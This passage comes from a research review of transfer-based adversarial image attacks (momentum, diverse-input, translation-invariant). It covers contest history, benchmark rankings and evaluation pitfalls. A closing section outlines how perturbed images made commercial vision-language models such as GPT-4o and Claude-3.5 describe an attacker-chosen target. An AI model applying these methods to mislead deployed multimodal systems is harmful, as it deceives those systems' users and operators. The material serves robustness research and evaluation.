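Gradient smoothing is the best evidence that a contest idea influenced later work. The method passed from toshi-k to NorthWestSec, and Sharma's team used it to win CAAD's targeted track. TSAIL came second in that track, the third-placed team also smoothed its gradients, and TSAIL published TI about six months later. TSAIL may have learned of smoothing there, but it could also have arrived at TI independently by asking why defended models resisted transfer attacks. The TI paper added a derivation and much wider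 tests, and other researchers adopted its version.

The generator by iwiwi won a contest and its code was public, but it evidently did not become a standard baseline. The doubled generator beat momentum against the strongest defences in Sharma's tests, yet neither Zhao and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues include iwiwi's generator in their comparisons. The generators they test come from later conference papers.

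### How MI, DI and TI rank in 2026

Wang and colleagues computed most of their non-targeted attacks on a single ResNet-50, with a perturbation budget of 16 and ten steps. They tested the images on seven other undefended networks, four of them vision transformers, and on five defences. They tested TI and DI only in combination with momentum. The table gives success rates in per cent. The averages exclude the ResNet-50 surrogate, which Wang and colleagues include in theirs.

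| Attack | Undefended networks, average | Guided denoiser | Adversarially trained network | Five defences, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | 19.6 | 5.9 | 39.7 | 24.6 |
| MI | 34.3 | 17.9 | 40.6 | 31.5 |
| TI with MI | 31.1 | 25.4 | 41.7 | 37.7 |
| DI with MI | 50.9 | 42.0 | 41.4 | 38.1 |
| DEM, several resized copies per step | 76.4 | 74.8 | 45.5 | 50.2 |
| OPS, many transformations with random perturbations | 96.5 | 98.1 | 60.9 | 82.0 |

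All three contest-era methods now perform far worse than the best attacks. In Wang and colleagues' averages, 20 of the other 26 gradient-based attacks beat MI. Among the 19 attacks that transform the input, DI ranks 14th and TI ranks last. But momentum is still the default update for four of the benchmark's six categories of attack, so many of the methods that beat MI also use momentum.

TI ranks last partly because of the choice of targets. Its smoothing lowered success on undefended networks by about three points but raised it on defences by six. Against DiffPure, which cleans pictures with a diffusion model, TI reached 32.3%, compared with 19.9% for DI and 13.3% for momentum alone. TI's designers reported the same pattern in 2019. On the adversarially trained network, the older methods' success rates were within two points of the basic iterative method's.

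These attacks also transfer poorly to vision transformers, which were rarely included in the early tests. DI fooled the convolutional network VGG-16 on 71.0% of images but the transformer ViT on only 27.5%. With momentum alone, the rates were 57.9% and 14.5%.

The benchmark in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) compares combinations of techniques on ten families of networks, but does not rank the combination of MI, DI and TI that won the 2021 unrestricted contest. Ten combinations with average success rates of about 56% all include DI and TI, along with other techniques. Adding momentum (MI) to one of them lowered its average slightly, from 56.3% to 55.9%.

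Whether DI helps depends on the surrogate. *The Scissors Effect* reports average attack success rates on four undefended ImageNet networks. With an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate, adding DI to momentum raised the rate from 44.0% to 58.6%. With an adversarially trained surrogate, it lowered the rate from 76.0% to 65.7%. Switching to the robust surrogate without DI therefore raised the rate more than adding DI to the ordinary one. The tests did not cover ensembles, so they don't show whether DI hurt contest entries that mixed ordinary and robust networks, such as fangzheng00's.

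Targeted attacks have improved the most since 2017. *Improving the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples through Object-Based Diverse Input* (2022) describes DI, MI and TI, combined with a loss based directly on the target class's logit, as the best previously reported method. In the 2026 benchmark, L2T, which searches for good combinations of transformations at each step, produced the chosen label on 41.5% to 93.6% of pictures across the four transformers. Plain averaging over several convolutional surrogates succeeded on less than 1% of pictures for each transformer. Most targeted attacks, including L2T, still failed almost completely against the adversarially trained network, although OPS reached 45.2%.

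### Unequal settings, old targets and visible changes

A new attack can look better than an old one because it uses more computation. Several later methods average gradients over many altered copies of a picture at each step, but their developers compared them with versions of DI and TI that used one copy. Zhao and colleagues considered only about half of the published comparisons fair. When they gave every method the same number of copies, DI beat all the later input-transformation attacks they tested, and TI did consistently worse than DI.

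The 2026 results support the point about copies. DEM, a simple extension of DI that averages over several resized copies of the picture, outperforms a number of later attacks. But the best new methods score well above DEM, so DI's lead over its successors holds only for the older attacks that Zhao and colleagues included. The 2026 ranking also does not equalise computation, because Wang and colleagues fix the number of steps but let each attack use its own number of copies. They ask researchers to report the amount of computation in future work.

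The same problem affects ensembles. Wang and colleagues conclude that methods which reweight the surrogates or adjust their gradients do better than plain averaging. But in their non-targeted results, plain averaging scored 66.8% on average. Three of the four methods they cite as support scored lower, and the fourth scored 67.1%.

They also warn against old target models. Torchvision, a widely used library of trained networks, has newer weights for its ResNet models that were trained with stronger data augmentation and are more resistant to attack, so a researcher who tests against the old weights may overrate an attack. Another common mistake is to test images with fractional pixel values, which ordinary picture files cannot store. In the 2021 unrestricted contest, by contrast, entrants uploaded pictures and faced newer targets in the second stage.

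Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, object that most transfer research assumes the attacker has a surrogate trained on the same data as the target. Real attackers may not have one, and they cite cases in which an unsuitable surrogate lowered success by 40%. The objection also applies to much of the contest work, because entrants used ImageNet classifiers to attack other ImageNet classifiers. The live attack on Amazon's celebrity recognition service in 2018 was more realistic in this respect, but it was a very small test.

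A limit on each pixel is also a poor measure of visibility. Changing every pixel by 16 satisfies the same limit as changing a tenth of them by 16, but people notice it much more easily. Zhao and colleagues used five measures of image quality and a user study, and found that almost all transfer attacks were more visible than PGD under the same limit. Chen and colleagues report that Advers had left momentum out of its 2021 entry for this reason.

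The contests avoided only some of these problems. Under CAAD's time limit, every extra gradient used up some of an entrant's allotted time. In the 2021 final, people rated the pictures. But in the first two stages of the 2021 contest, teams computed their attacks on their own machines, so a team with more hardware could use more copies and more surrogate models.

### Attacks on vision-language models

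Vision-language models answer questions about pictures in free text, so an attacker has no fixed list of classes to choose from. Li and colleagues instead choose a target picture and change the original until three surrogate networks, all versions of CLIP, compute similar features for both. At each step, the program crops a random region covering at least half of the picture and enlarges it to full size. It then averages the similarity to the target over the three surrogates and takes a signed gradient step.

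The resulting pictures made OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1 describe the target instead of the original more than 90% of the time. An earlier ensemble attack succeeded 22% of the time against Google's Bard. Matching the uncropped picture at every step gave the highest similarity on the surrogates but the lowest success on the commercial models. This resembles the overfitting that Dong and colleagues described in 2017.

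This attack keeps the ensemble and the random transformation from the contest methods but uses neither momentum nor smoothing. Li and colleagues chose the basic iterative method for simplicity and note that other update rules would also work, so their result does not show that momentum is useless here.

Xu and colleagues use only one CLIP model to compute a single perturbation that an attacker can add to any picture. The attacker describes the target class in words, and the program randomly changes the picture's scale, rotation and position during optimisation. Success rates reached 85% on ImageNet pictures, 84% on image search engines such as Google and Baidu, and 80% on GPT-4 and Claude-3.5. These are the best results across many models and targets, so typical rates are lower.

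*Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) reports that its attack raised the success rate from 52.7% to 67.7% on Claude-3.5 and from 58.7% to 67.5% on GPT-4o. An attack counts as successful if the model's caption fits the picture less well by an automatic measure. This is easier than making the model describe a chosen target, so the rates are not comparable with Li and colleagues'. The companies have since replaced the models in all three studies with newer ones.

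### How much credit the contests deserve

The NIPS 2017 competition appears to have influenced later research more than any of the Chinese contests did. It was the first public test of momentum against unknown defences, produced the earliest smoothed-gradient attack among these entries, and supplied images and defences that researchers still use. Momentum would probably have reached adversarial attacks without a contest, since it was already a familiar way to improve gradient methods and Dong took the idea from them. DI would probably have appeared too, because Huang and Xie's group developed similar ideas separately. The competition mattered much more for the shared images and the collection of defences, because individual researchers had less reason to build them.

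The dates suggest that MI, DI and TI did not originate in the Chinese contests. MI and DI were public before CAAD opened, and TI was public two years before AdvRandom won with all three. Work on targeted attacks had adopted the same combination by 2022, and the paper on object-based diverse input took its settings from an earlier research paper, not from a contest report. The comparisons of 2023 and 2026 do not list any of the top five teams' entries in the unrestricted contest by name.

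Later researchers also mostly credit the methods to papers. Wang and colleagues attribute MI, DI and TI to the papers that introduced them, while Li and colleagues cite the NIPS competition as the source of their images. Citation counts could show how widely researchers use the MI paper, but not whether they first heard of momentum from a contest, a library or a colleague.

The Chinese contests more plausibly influenced several later developments. Sharma's work on low-frequency attacks began with a puzzle in his CAAD results. Adaptive Auto Attack and AdvRandom's method for choosing a budget grew out of 2021 entries, when the rules rewarded using fewer gradient calculations and making smaller changes. Their developers might have had these ideas anyway, but the rules gave them a specific reason to pursue the work. Three of the top five teams in the unrestricted contest combined MI, DI and TI,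 and a fourth used DI and TI without MI. People rated the pictures these teams submitted, a test of the methods that the original papers had not included.
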